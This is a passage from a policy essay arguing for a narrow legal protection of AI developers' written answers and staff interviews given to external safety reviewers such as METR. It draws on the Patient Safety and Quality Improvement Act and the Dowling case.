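Companies and reviewers can make a good argument for some legal protection. An engineer who expects an investigator to read her answers to a reviewer will write less, or ask a lawyer to write them. Once lawyers handle the analysis, it may become legally privileged, and Anthropic's terms do not let METR see privileged material. A developer that fears the FTC could then end up withholding its most candid safety analysis from its reviewer as well as from the public.

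American law already protects some safety discussions. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report mistakes to patient safety organisations, and patients generally can't use the reports in lawsuits. The protection doesn't cover the original medical records, so a hospital can't hide a fact just by including it in a report.

The argument against broad protection is that companies already have reasons to look for faults, and people who suffer harm need evidence. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from disclosure in an injured seaman's lawsuit, partly because companies already have reasons to conduct such reviews. An AI developer would have even more to gain from broad protection, because it could give a friendly reviewer its most damaging documents and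 then claim they were confidential.

A narrow rule could meet most of these objections. It would stop private plaintiffs from using staff interviews and written answers prepared for a reviewer, but they could still use test results, incident records and public statements in court. Regulators could still see everything except legally privileged advice. The developer would lose the protection if it had lied to the reviewer, so it would be safer for an engineer to admit a doubt than for the developer to conceal it.
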